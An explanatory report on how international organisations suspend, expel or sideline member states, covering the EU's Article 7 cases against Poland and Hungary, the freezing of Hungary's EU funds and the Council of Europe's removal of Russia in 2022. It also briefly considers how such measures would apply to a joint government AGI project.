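# Suspending or Expelling Member States That Turn Authoritarian or Aggressive, and Whether a Joint AGI Project Could Do It

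## What does it mean to suspend, expel or sideline a member state?

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to do something together, such as running a common market, managing fish stocks or keeping the peace. Political scientists usually reserve the term for bodies that also have at least three member states and their own secretariat. Researchers have catalogued 534 of them, according to an explainer by the international relations scholars Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas on the politics site Good Authority. Joining is voluntary, and states tend to stay for decades.

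Now and then a member turns into something the others did not sign up to. Soldiers depose an elected president, or an elected government takes control of the courts, the media or the conduct of elections. Political scientists call both democratic backsliding. Or a member invades its neighbour. The rest can carry on as before, or they can take something away from the offender, and what they take ranges from a few invitations to membership itself. From the mildest step to the most severe, the terms are these, with withdrawal at the end because the departing state takes that step itself:

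- Sidelining reduces a member's influence without formally suspending it, for example by withholding money or deciding in a smaller group. In 2022, as Buscemi, in *Outcasting the Aggressor*, recounts, the World Bank Group halted new lending to Russia, which remained a member.
- Suspension takes away some or all membership rights, such as voting or attending, for a time, while the state remains a member. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did this to Syria in April 2021.
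- Expulsion ends a state's membership against its will. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.
- Withdrawal is a state's own decision to leave, as when the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020.

The boundaries between these measures are less clear than the list suggests. Martina Buscemi, an international lawyer, catalogued the formal measures that organisations took against Russia between 24 February and 20 June 2022. She found that thirteen organisations had acted and that only the Council of Europe had expelled Russia. The Danube Commission, which oversees navigation on the river, did not formally suspend Russia, but it rejected the credentials of Russia's representatives and kept them out of its meetings, which may have had much the same effect.

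Suspension, or the prospect of it, can also end in withdrawal. Russia announced that it was leaving the World Tourism Organization shortly before the other members voted to suspend it, and it also left the UN Human Rights Council. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after regional organisations had suspended them over coups, which *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes to saving face. Many lawyers prefer suspension to expulsion because the organisation can keep pressing a member that is still inside, and Schermers and Blokker's handbook, quoted by Buscemi, calls expulsion "a token of impotence". If the suspended state leaves anyway, the organisation loses much of that advantage.

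### How often it happens

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who have made the fullest count, found 488 exits from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions. The suspensions, the earliest in 1939, include the few expulsions, because organisations use the two words interchangeably and, as the pair explain in Good Authority, only a handful of expulsions have been permanent. Suspension is rare, at a little over one a year across several hundred organisations. Almost 70% of suspensions followed political backsliding. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined up to 2022.

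Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) gathered their cases mainly from news reports, supplemented by archives and other sources, according to their summary of *Exit from International Organizations*. That method should catch dramatic exits but is probably weaker on disputes in obscure technical bodies. The count leaves out sidelining, informal clubs such as the G7, and bodies without their own secretariat, so it omits Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council. It also excludes threats that were never carried out, which by some calculations make up about 90% of threats to withdraw.

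### Five features for comparing the mechanisms

Procedures for dealing with an offending member differ in what triggers them, who judges, how large a majority they need, what the member loses and how it gets back in.

The trigger may be a change of regime at home or an attack abroad. A coup is easy to identify because it has a date and known culprits. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 provides for sanctions after "unconstitutional changes of government", which in practice has mostly meant military coups. Hellquist and Palestini (2020), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, point out that this narrow rule shielded incumbent autocrats who broke democratic norms. A later African charter also covers incumbents who refuse to hand over power after losing an election, or who amend the constitution to hinder democratic change. But a broader rule leaves more room to argue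 about whether a member has broken it.

Invasions are also easy to see, but few organisations exist to deal with them. A body for postal services or marine science has to explain why it should respond to a war. In 2022, China, Brazil, Indonesia and several other members of the International Labour Organization argued that it was the wrong place to discuss security.

The other member governments nearly always decide whether to sanction a state. In every regional organisation that Hellquist and Palestini's collection covers, national representatives deliberate and vote on sanctions, and courts play no significant part. According to Buscemi, the accused state has no formal procedure for challenging or appealing the decision. This arrangement allows quick decisions but invites accusations of double standards, because the governments judging the accused state are also its allies, customers and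 rivals.

The majority needed varies from a fraction of the members to all of them, and the way of counting can matter as much as the number. The World Tourism Organization requires two thirds of the members "present and voting", which normally excludes abstentions. According to press reports cited by Buscemi, 40 members voted to suspend Russia, 11 voted against and 40 abstained. The motion passed even though fewer than half of the members present voted for it, and it would have failed under a rule requiring two thirds of everyone present. Other organisations require unanimity, but members sometimes act without it. The Arab League imposed sanctions on Libya and Syria in 2011 without the unanimity its own rules prescribed. *The Limits of Expulsion* cites both procedure and the motives of the leading power to explain why Russia remained a member of major institutions after its attacks on Ukraine.

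What the member loses depends on what the organisation supplies. Exclusion from a customs union or common market can be expensive, while a member excluded from a body that mostly holds meetings loses its vote, its seat and some standing. Formal sanctions also carry a stigma, which Buscemi thinks may hurt the offender more than the lost benefits do. The African Union, for example, marks members under sanctions with an asterisk on its website.

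Most suspension decisions include specific conditions for return, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that almost 80% of suspended states return to the same organisation, compared with about half of those that withdraw. The 80% is not a success rate, because organisations sometimes readmit a state that has only partly met their conditions. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether suspension changes a government's behaviour at all.

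### Where the legal power comes from

The simplest basis for suspending or expelling a member is an express clause in the founding treaty. Many organisations, though not all, have one for suspension. Of the eleven regional organisations that Hellquist and Palestini tabulate, eight have formal provisions for sanctions against members, but they chose those eleven for a study of sanctions and democracy, so the proportion is weak evidence about organisations in general. Expulsion clauses are rarer. Most organisations, notably the European Union, have no power to expel members, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022).

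The United Nations Charter provides for both suspension and expulsion in its membership chapter, *Chapter II*. Under Article 5, the General Assembly may, on the Security Council's recommendation, suspend a member from exercising the rights and privileges of membership if the Council has already taken "preventive or enforcement action" against it. The Council alone may restore those rights and privileges. Under Article 6, the Assembly may expel a member that has "persistently violated" the Charter's principles, again on the Council's recommendation.

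Both routes require a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto. No permanent member can therefore be suspended or expelled without its own consent, and neither can a state that one of the five chooses to protect. No state has ever been expelled, the American broadcaster ABC10 reported, citing the UN. *Article 5*, part of the UN's running survey of how it has applied its Charter, notes that members often proposed measures under that article during the years under review, but neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly took any step to start them. In 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. It acted under the resolution that had created that council, rather than under either Charter article, so it did not need a recommendation from the Security Council.

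Some organisations have suspended members without a clause that covers the case. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental science organisation, suspended Russia in 2022 by 18 votes to 1 with one abstention, although its convention provides for the loss of rights only when a member fails to pay its dues. The Caribbean Community and the Central American Integration System have also suspended members, though neither has a formal sanctions provision. The natural defence is that an organisation has an implied power to do what its purpose requires, even if its founders did not write it down.

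International organisations have only the powers that their members confer on them, so Buscemi finds it hard to read a power to punish into a treaty that doesn't mention one. But she accepts that a treaty allowing full suspension arguably includes the smaller power to suspend some rights.

Some experts claim that members could also suspend or expel a state without relying on the organisation's own rules, by using Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Mańko, 2023, *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*). The Convention is the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, and an organisation's founding document is a treaty. Under Article 60, violating a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose is a material breach. The other parties may then, by unanimous agreement, suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, either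 between themselves and the offending state or among everyone.

Article 60 is difficult to apply to these cases. The breach has to be of the treaty in question, and it is not obvious that invading Ukraine violates a convention on marine science. Organisations tried to address this in 2022 by appealing to their founding purposes, such as the peaceful pursuit of science. Article 60 also gives the right to the other parties acting unanimously, whereas organisations usually act through a council that votes by majority. At the Danube Commission nine members voted for the measures against Russia, one voted against and one abstained, so even if the vote against was Russia's own, the other members were arguably not unanimous. Buscemi also argues that Article 60 exists to release the injured parties from a bargain that the other side has broken, while the 2022 measures aimed to make Russia stop. That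 looks more like a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another's wrong, and lawyers dispute whether an organisation may use countermeasures against its own members.

Buscemi doubts that judges will ever get to rule on these questions, because political bodies control the whole process. At the International Labour Organization, even the states that opposed the measures did not object to the missing legal basis. In practice, a demanding voting rule seems to have restrained organisations more than a weak legal basis has. The table compares the two UN clauses with Article 60 on the five features.

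| | UN Charter, Article 5 | UN Charter, Article 6 | Vienna Convention, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Security Council action against the member | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | Material breach of the treaty |
| Who judges | Security Council, then General Assembly | Security Council, then General Assembly | The other parties |
| Majority | Council recommendation, open to veto, then two thirds of the Assembly's votes | Council recommendation, open to veto, then two thirds of the Assembly's votes | All the other parties |
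| What the member loses | Exercise of rights and privileges | Membership | The treaty's benefits, in part or in whole |
| Return | The Security Council restores the rights | No special route; a new application for membership | No special route; a new agreement |

### Why a joint AGI project is a harder case

A joint AGI project is a proposed project in which several governments would fund, own and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people can do. Its founders could write whatever suspension clause they liked, which would avoid the legal doubts above, but an ejected member could keep much of what it had gained from the project. Every measure described so far works by cutting a state off from something the organisation supplies; the jurist Wolfgang Friedmann, whom Buscemi quotes, located the essential sanction in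 "the privilege of membership and participation in the common activities". Members can withhold loans and votes, but they cannot take back knowledge. A state with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could keep running that model on any sufficiently powerful computers, and the engineers it had lent to the project would return knowing a good deal about how to train the next one. The remaining members could still refuse it new models, new research and chips, but the effect would depend on how quickly the old models became outdated. Ejection might also free the state from any rules on safe use it had accepted as a member, just when it had most reason to resent them. For these reasons, several published designs for such a project try to prevent any single member from holding usable copies from the start.

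## Why did the European Union never take away Hungary's or Poland's vote?

The European Union cannot expel a member. Its heaviest penalty for a government that dismantles democracy is suspension under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets the other governments take away a country's vote in the Council, where national ministers pass EU laws and agree on foreign policy. EU institutions have started the procedure twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but neither country lost its vote. By contrast, the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, removed Russia within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

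Part of the reason is a voting rule that lets one friendly government block the suspension of another's vote. That rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the procedure stalled at its first step, where a single government could not have blocked it.

### How Article 7 works

Article 7 protects the values in Article 2 of the treaty, among them democracy, equality, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Its reach is wide. The EU can apply it even to matters that otherwise belong to national governments, as the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025) points out. A country loses its vote only after three separate decisions:

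1. The Council finds "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the values. A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) can propose this finding. Parliament must consent and four fifths of the Council must agree. The Council has to hear the accused government first and may send it recommendations. The finding carries no penalty.
2. The European Council, where the national leaders meet, finds "a serious and persistent breach". The leaders must be unanimous, and Parliament must consent again. Only a third of the member states or the Commission can propose this finding, so Parliament cannot start it.
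3. The Council suspends some of the country's rights by a qualified majority. These can include its vote. The country must still obey EU law.

Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's other main treaty, excludes the accused state from the count, which leaves 26 of the 27 members. A four-fifths majority is therefore 21 states. The unanimous finding needs the agreement of all 26, except that an abstention does not block it. Suspension needs a larger qualified majority than ordinary EU laws do. At least 19 of the remaining states (72%) must vote for it, and they must contain at least 65% of the remaining population.

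| Decision | Votes needed | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | 21 of 26 | Six governments voting against or abstaining |
| Serious and persistent breach | No vote against among the 26 | One government voting against |
| Suspension of rights | 19 of 26, with 65% of their population | Eight governments, or governments representing more than 35% of the population |

The final vote would be fairly easy to win, but it can't be held until the leaders have unanimously judged against the accused country. Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question" from voting, so Hungary and Poland could each veto a judgment against the other. Between 2017 and 2023 allied nationalist governments ran both countries, and Hungary's had said publicly that it would veto sanctions on Poland. The other states could have tried to judge both at once and bar each from voting on the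 other, but the treaty refers to a single accused state, so the EU's Court of Justice would have had to accept a reading that the text does not obviously support.

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, lost Poland's protection when Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, but by then another ally, Robert Fico, was back in power in Slovakia. According to *Asul din mâneca lui Orbán*, a February 2026 report in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, the Article 7 procedure could not advance as long as Fico backed Orbán.

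These rules would be even harder to use in a smaller group. If a joint AGI project of ten states copied them, a warning would need four fifths of the nine states other than the accused, which means eight votes, so two allies of the accused could block even a warning. With five states, a warning would need the votes of all four others.

### The Polish and Hungarian cases

The Commission opened the Polish case in December 2017, after the Law and Justice party (PiS) passed a series of laws that increased political control over the courts. The EU still had 28 members, so a finding of clear risk needed 22 votes out of 27. The Council held hearings but never voted on whether there was such a risk. PiS lost power after the election of October 2023, and the Tusk government presented a plan for restoring the rule of law. The Commission released Poland's blocked EU money and closed the case in May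 2024.

*Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice 2026), a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that the closure came too early. The plan depended on people the new government did not control. The president, first Andrzej Duda and then Karol Nawrocki, could veto reforms, and Tusk lacked the two-thirds majority he needed to change the constitution. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and a chamber of its Supreme Court were not independent courts, and neither has since been reformed. About a third of Polish judges, and 60% of those on the Supreme Court, owe their appointments to a judicial council that the Court of Justice considers unlawfully established. The Polish case ended because the government changed, although much of the damage to the courts remained.

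The European Parliament started the case against Hungary in September 2018, citing corruption, attacks on judicial independence and media freedom, and the treatment of minorities and migrants. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast and passed by 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. Hungary challenged the result at the Court of Justice, arguing that abstentions should count as votes cast, which would have lowered the share in favor to just under 65%. It lost in 2021.

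After that, the Council mostly held hearings. By November 2025 it had held nine on Hungary. According to the Parliament, the Council had never tried to determine whether a clear risk existed and had sent Hungary no recommendations. Meanwhile V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates the world's political systems, had classed the country as an electoral autocracy. The Parliament also asked for action toward a finding of a "serious and persistent breach", which it has no right to propose itself.

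Unanimity does not explain why the Council never voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Hungary needed six governments to block that finding, and Poland or Slovakia was only one. Several other explanations are plausible. The finding would have carried no penalty but would have offended a government whose consent the others regularly needed for sanctions and budgets. A failed vote would have looked like an acquittal. Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged until 2021 to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament and the party family of many of the heads of government who would have had to act against him. Maurice says the EPP protected him.

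Nobody called the vote, so nobody knows whether the 21 votes were ever there. But the reluctance continued after Orbán had left the EPP and the Polish alliance had ended. In February 2026, while Hungary was obstructing aid to Ukraine, the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, still rejected calls to remove its vote and said he was sure that Hungary could be persuaded. In Reporter.gr's *Κρίση του κράτους δικαίου στην Ουγγαρία*, Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the Parliament's work on Hungary, blames the Commission and the Council. She thinks their lack of decisive action made it easier for Hungary's government to go on eroding democracy.

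### Withholding money

The EU got further by using its budget. Since 2021, a regulation on budget conditionality has allowed the Council to withhold EU money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law put that money at risk. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council adopts them by an ordinary qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population. The accused state can still vote, but blocking the decision takes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, so two governments cannot protect each other.

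The regulation requires an easier majority than Article 7 but covers far fewer problems. A breach has to affect the EU's finances directly enough, so rigged procurement qualifies but political capture of a television station generally doesn't. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), written jointly by several Hungarian human rights groups, defends Article 7 because it covers problems that the EU's other tools miss, such as an electoral system tilted towards the ruling party.

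The Council used the regulation against Hungary on 15 December 2022, after finding problems with public procurement, prosecutors, conflicts of interest and the fight against corruption. It froze about €6.3 billion, which was 55% of the commitments in three programmes of cohesion funding, the money the EU spends on developing poorer regions. It also barred new EU grants to Hungary's public-interest trusts, foundations to which Orbán's government had transferred many universities and whose boards were open to political influence. Their universities could no longer sign new agreements under Erasmus+, the student exchange programme, or Horizon Europe, the research programme, which harmed students and researchers who had not broken any rule. Two years later the Commission judged that a new Hungarian law on the trusts did not remove the risk of conflicts of interest on their boards, according to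 PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*.

The December 2022 decision covered only part of the blocked money. Hungary also could not draw any of its €10.4 billion share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund until it met 27 conditions, known as super milestones, on corruption, courts and auditing. Other cohesion money depended on academic freedom, asylum rights and a law restricting what children may see about homosexuality and transgender people. Maurice puts the total blocked in April 2026 at about €18 billion. In June 2024 the Court of Justice also began fining Hungary €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling on asylum, and by the April 2026 election the daily fines alone had passed €600 million.

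Hungary permanently lost some of the frozen money because EU budget commitments expire. More than €1 billion lapsed at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025, about €2.1 billion in all, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Ungarn*. These expiry dates made the freeze a penalty as well as a delay, and gave any Hungarian government a deadline for unlocking the rest.

Hungary still had its veto, and critics suspected that the Commission was releasing money to keep Hungary from using it. In December 2023 the Commission unblocked €10.2 billion of cohesion funds after Hungary changed its rules on the courts, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). The decision came a day before a summit at which EU leaders were to discuss membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued over the release. In February 2026 an adviser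 to the Court of Justice recommended annulling it in a non-binding opinion, because the required reforms had not yet taken effect, according to Reuters' *EU court should annul resumption of EU payments to Hungary, adviser says* (2026).

A smaller episode followed in September 2025, when the Commission let Hungary move €545 million between programmes, which qualified it for €163 million in additional advance payments. The Parliament noted reports that linked the decision to Hungary's consent to new sanctions on Russia. Neither episode proves that the Commission traded money for Hungary's cooperation, but both show the weakness of withholding money from a government that can still block EU decisions.

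The EU's Court of Justice needs no government's permission to rule, and it went further than the ministers had. On 21 April 2026 it ruled on Hungary's 2021 law about what children may see and found, for the first time, that a member state had breached the values in Article 2 themselves. Earlier proceedings had used Article 2 mostly as background. Wahl (2026) notes in *Hungary*, a chronology of the year's rule-of-law developments, that the Court reserved such findings for "manifest and particularly serious breaches". Governments that dislike judging each other now have an alternative, but it is slow. The ruling came almost five years after the law and nine days after Orbán had lost the election.

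### Deciding without Hungary

The other governments also sidelined Hungary. In December 2023 Orbán left the room at a summit while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. From 2025 on, when he would not sign their joint positions on Ukraine, they published them in the name of the remaining states. By March 2026 they were keeping Hungary out of some sensitive talks for fear of leaks to Russia, according to a Politico report that Maurice cites.

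These methods worked where the treaties allowed a majority or a smaller group to go ahead, but failed where some part of the decision still needed every member's agreement. In December 2025 the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion under an arrangement that spared Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia the cost. Hungary then held up the necessary legislation for two months and lifted its veto only on 23 April 2026 (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). Another veto, on repaying member states for weapons they had sent to Ukraine, lasted two years and ended under the new government, according to Ukrinform's *Hungary lifts block on Ukraine arms reimbursements*. The other 26 eventually got what they wanted in both cases, but would have got it sooner if Hungary's vote had been suspended.

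### What has happened since the April 2026 election

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, won 141 of the 199 seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to change the constitution. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. On 29 May he and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that Hungary could have €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion money if it carried out the agreed reforms.

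Several of those reforms followed quickly. Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. By the autumn it had amended more than 100 laws, according to the government's account in Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). On 13 October the Council lifted the measures of December 2022. That freed the €4.2 billion that had not yet lapsed and allowed the barred universities to rejoin Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe in spring 2027.

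The €4.2 billion will arrive in stages, as Hungary documents its spending. Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei* reports that a further €2.2 billion of cohesion funds still depends on academic freedom, and that in October the Commission was still assessing whether Hungary had met the conditions for the recovery money. Bonini (2026) reports that none of the recovery money had reached Hungary by 10 July, when the Council approved a revised plan for spending it. The EU has therefore been somewhat more careful than it was with Poland, where, in Maurice's account, it released everything at once and kept no means of pressing for the remaining reforms. Magyar also has the constitutional majority that Tusk lacked, so he has less excuse for delay.

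The Article 7 case has moved more slowly than the money. In June, Magyar and the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, agreed to aim to close it by the autumn (Zádori, 2026, *Végleg lezárulhat a csörte az Európai Parlament és Magyarország között*), but they missed that target. The Council discussed Hungary on 26 May and 16 June without closing the case, and returned to it on 13 October, the day it released the money. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, reported very good progress. He also said the Commission could not end the procedure itself, because that decision belonged to the Parliament, which had begun the procedure, or to the Council (European Pravda, *У Єврокомісії нагадали, що не можуть самі зняти процедуру проти Угорщини*).

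Hungarian civil society groups have been more cautious. Their autumn statement, HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*, welcomed the reforms but called them "far from comprehensive". In the summer, the Helsinki Committee and its partners had warned that a government with a two-thirds majority needs lasting institutional checks, because democracy otherwise depends on that government's self-restraint. As of September, the government had not repealed the law that the Court of Justice ruled against in April, and Strik counts its repeal among the criteria for closing the case.

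### Did the frozen money help to defeat Orbán?

In a European Parliament debate on 24 November 2026, Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Social Democratic member, argued that Orbán could not have built what she called a mafia state without European money. She said his defeat soon after the money stopped in 2022 proved it, the Croatian news site tportal reported.

Some evidence fits her account. Hungary's share of the recovery fund was worth 5.3% of its annual GDP, or about 1% a year if paid evenly over five years, which is enough to matter to a government. Tisza also campaigned on getting the money back and presented restoring the rule of law partly as the way to do it, so the freeze gave the opposition a promise that voters could understand. Poland's PiS government lost its election in 2023 while €137 billion was frozen.

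The timing supports her argument less well. Orbán lost more than three years after the December 2022 decision, and in between the Commission had released €10.2 billion. He also had other problems. Inflation passed 25% in early 2023, the highest rate in the EU. In February 2024 the country's president, a Fidesz politician, resigned after it emerged that she had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. That scandal launched Magyar's political career and gave opponents, who had long divided their votes, one strong candidate. Voters also had a good deal of corruption to resent after Orbán's sixteen years in power. The freeze may have made some of these problems worse, for instance by weakening the currency, which makes it even harder to separate the causes.

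Frozen money could also have helped Orbán with some voters, because a government under outside pressure can ask its citizens to rally against the outsiders. Kinga Gál, a Fidesz politician who leads the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, called the Article 7 case "blackmail" in the November debate, according to ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026).

A serious test would compare districts that relied heavily on EU projects with districts that did not, or ask voters whom they blamed for the missing money. Dobrev did neither. Two governments lost elections while their funds were frozen, but two cases are too few to show a pattern, especially since both countries also had high inflation. The freeze probably hurt Fidesz a little, but that is unlikely to explain Tisza's landslide.

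There is better evidence that money affected what governments did in office. Orbán's government changed the rules for allocating cases at Hungary's top court shortly before the Commission released the €10.2 billion, and it tried at least once to satisfy the Commission on the university trusts. These concessions were narrow, and the Helsinki Committee reports that the judicial reform ran into problems in practice. Magyar's government went much further in a few months, but it had campaigned on doing so, and the money may mainly have determined the order and speed of its reforms.

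### Is the procedure partisan?

Fidesz has always said the EU was punishing Hungary for its views on migration and Ukraine, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2018 vote, in which many members of its own party family, the EPP, supported opening the case. The complaint that the EU goes easy on its friends is more serious, and Fidesz's opponents make it too. Maurice notes that critics saw the closure of Poland's case as political because von der Leyen and Tusk both belong to the EPP, and that she had signalled her intention to release the Polish funds before the election there. He also says the EPP shielded Orbán for years. In November, Dobrev accused the EPP of looking away for more than a decade.

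Magyar's party also belongs to the EPP, and some of his methods would have alarmed Brussels if Orbán had used them. A constitutional amendment of 13 July 2026 immediately removed Hungary's president from office, and a new age limit ended the terms of four Constitutional Court judges. Patryk Jaki, a Polish conservative in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had frozen Polish money over similar measures and was now making an exception, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026). The newspaper is pro-Fidesz, but Wahl's chronology confirms the changes.

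Defenders argue that a government has to undo partisan appointments somehow, and that restoring a court differs from capturing one. This is reasonable, but any government that replaces judges can claim to be restoring the court. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee thought the question serious enough to publish criteria for removing officials lawfully.

Party loyalty explains only part of the EU's behaviour. The Commission is still holding back €2.2 billion from a government in von der Leyen's own party family. In November, Tisza's members of the European Parliament backed a Patriots amendment that condemned the use of EU funds for political pressure and demanded the return of all the suspended money. The EPP as a whole did not back it, and the amendment failed by 193 votes to 439 (Origo, *Még saját uniós képviselői is leszavazták Magyar Pétert az Európai Parlament ülésén*, 2026). The Court of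 Justice and independent researchers also supported the findings against Orbán's government. Partisanship seems to have influenced when the EU acted and when it stopped more than whether it had grounds to act.

The Parliament expects to vote in December 2026 on closing the Hungarian case. The EPP Group argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that Hungary no longer breaches EU values. The groups to its right, including Fidesz's, will probably vote with it, but because they never accepted the procedure. Socialists, Greens and the Left want more proof of reform. The liberals' position is less clear. Sophie Wilmès, a leading liberal, suggested reconsidering the case without writing "a blank cheque", while tportal's reporter expected the group to hold back.

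LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Euronews, gives the usual estimate that closing the case needs the votes of 480 of Parliament's 719 members. The EPP has 184 seats and the three groups to its right have almost 200, so together they would fall nearly 100 votes short. But 480 is two thirds of all members, and Article 354 requires only two thirds of the votes cast, if those votes are also a majority of all members. Maurice notes that the rules for closing a case are unclear. If Article 354 applies, the roughly 384 votes from these four groups would be enough as long as no more than 192 members voted against, so the Socialists and liberals could let the motion pass by abstaining. The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings* quotes Magyar as explaining that the Council would then have to close its own side of the procedure.

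## How did the Council of Europe remove Russia within three weeks?

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. Ten western European states founded it in 1949, and by early 2022 it had 47 members, including Turkey, the United Kingdom and all 27 EU states. It has no common market or large funds to withhold. Its main achievement is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that lets people take a government to the European Court of Human Rights once they have tried the courts at home. Each government has one vote in the Committee of Ministers, and members of national parliaments sit in the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE).

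Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996. It launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, lost its seats the next day and ceased to be a member on 16 March. The Council could act this quickly because its voting rule was easier to meet than the EU's, but its members had also tried a milder sanction on Russia after 2014, and it had gone badly.

### What the Statute allows

Article 3 of the founding Statute (Council of Europe, 1949, as amended) requires every member to accept the rule of law and human rights and to "collaborate sincerely and effectively" in the organisation's aims. The article doesn't mention attacks on other countries, and Article 1 excludes national defence from the Council's work. To treat the invasion as a breach, the Assembly relied partly on the Statute's preamble, which refers to peace based on justice, and partly on Russia's 1996 promise to settle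 disputes peacefully.

Membership can end in two ways. Under Article 7, a state notifies the Secretary General that it is withdrawing, and its membership ends at the close of that financial year, or of the next one if it gives notice in the last three months. Article 8 covers a member that has "seriously violated" Article 3. The Committee of Ministers may suspend its rights of representation and ask it to withdraw under Article 7. If it refuses, the Committee may decide that it has ceased to be a member from a date the Committee chooses. Since 1951 the Committee has had to consult the Assembly before asking a member to withdraw.

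Article 20 of the Statute does not require unanimity for decisions under Article 8, only two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. If all 47 states had voted, 32 votes would have been enough to pass the decision and 16 would have blocked it. The accused state can vote too, but it needs at least 15 others to help it block a decision, whereas under Article 7 of the EU treaty it needs only one.

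### From suspension to removal

Poland and Ukraine proposed the suspension, according to OC Media. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 42 of the 47 delegations voted for it on 25 February. MalaysiaNow's *Council of Europe suspends Russia over Ukraine invasion* cites press reports that Russia and Armenia voted against, Turkey abstained and Azerbaijan stayed away. All 27 EU governments voted in favour, including Hungary's.

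Suspension took away Russia's seats in the Committee and the Assembly but changed little else. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022), Russia still had to pay its contribution and obey the Convention, and the Russian judge stayed on the Court. At that point the EU did not present expulsion as the next step. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, stressed in *Decision by the Council of Europe Committee of Ministers* (2022), a statement of 2 March, that Russia remained a member and that Russian citizens had an interest in keeping the Convention's protection.

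That restraint lasted about a week. On 10 March the Committee asked the Assembly for its opinion on going further, and Russia's foreign ministry announced that day that it would no longer take part in the organisation. The Assembly met on 14 and 15 March. At 5.30 pm on the second day, during the debate, a Council spokesman announced that Russia had sent a letter giving notice of its withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *Russia announces its exit from Council of Europe*. The Assembly's president, Tiny Kox, told members that the letter did not affect their discussion. They then voted by 216 to 0, with 3 abstentions, for PACE's *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022), an opinion advising the Committee to ask Russia to withdraw immediately and, if it refused, to end its membership on the earliest possible date.

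The next day the Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022) notes Russia's letter but places the decision "in the context of the procedure launched under Article 8". The resolution contains no request for Russia to withdraw. The Committee had gone from the first stage of Article 8 to the last, and Völkerrechtsblog criticises it for not following the article's steps.

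Russia had just announced that it was leaving, which is the obvious defence for not asking it to leave. But if its letter was a valid notice under Article 7, Russia had already done what the Committee would have requested, and its membership should have run until 31 December. The Committee never explained why its own procedure took precedence. It probably wanted Russia's departure recorded as an expulsion, and the Council headed its announcement *The Russian Federation is excluded from the Council of Europe*. Russia, which insisted that it had left by choice, had little reason to dispute the date.

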